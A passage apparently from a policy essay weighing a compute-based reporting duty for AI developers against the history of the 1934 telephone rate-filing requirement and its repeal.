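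Rigid duties can also outlive their purpose. Congress wrote the telephone filing requirement in 1934, when AT&T dominated the industry. By 1994 the FCC had good reason to think that publishing every rate helped competitors match each other's prices, but the Supreme Court's ruling kept the requirement in place. In 1996 Congress expressly allowed the FCC to drop outdated requirements, and the commission ordered an end to most long-distance filings that year. A reporting duty based on operation counts could become outdated in the same way if developers find ways to build dangerous models with very little training.

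These arguments are strong against rigid licensing and against a reporting duty that covers 32 million businesses, but weaker against one that might cover 40. The sample statute still lets a new administration decide which companies to question or sue, and raise the threshold within the statute's limits. An administration that wanted to go further would need Congress to act, which might take years. Until then, companies would keep filing short reports that might no longer be needed.
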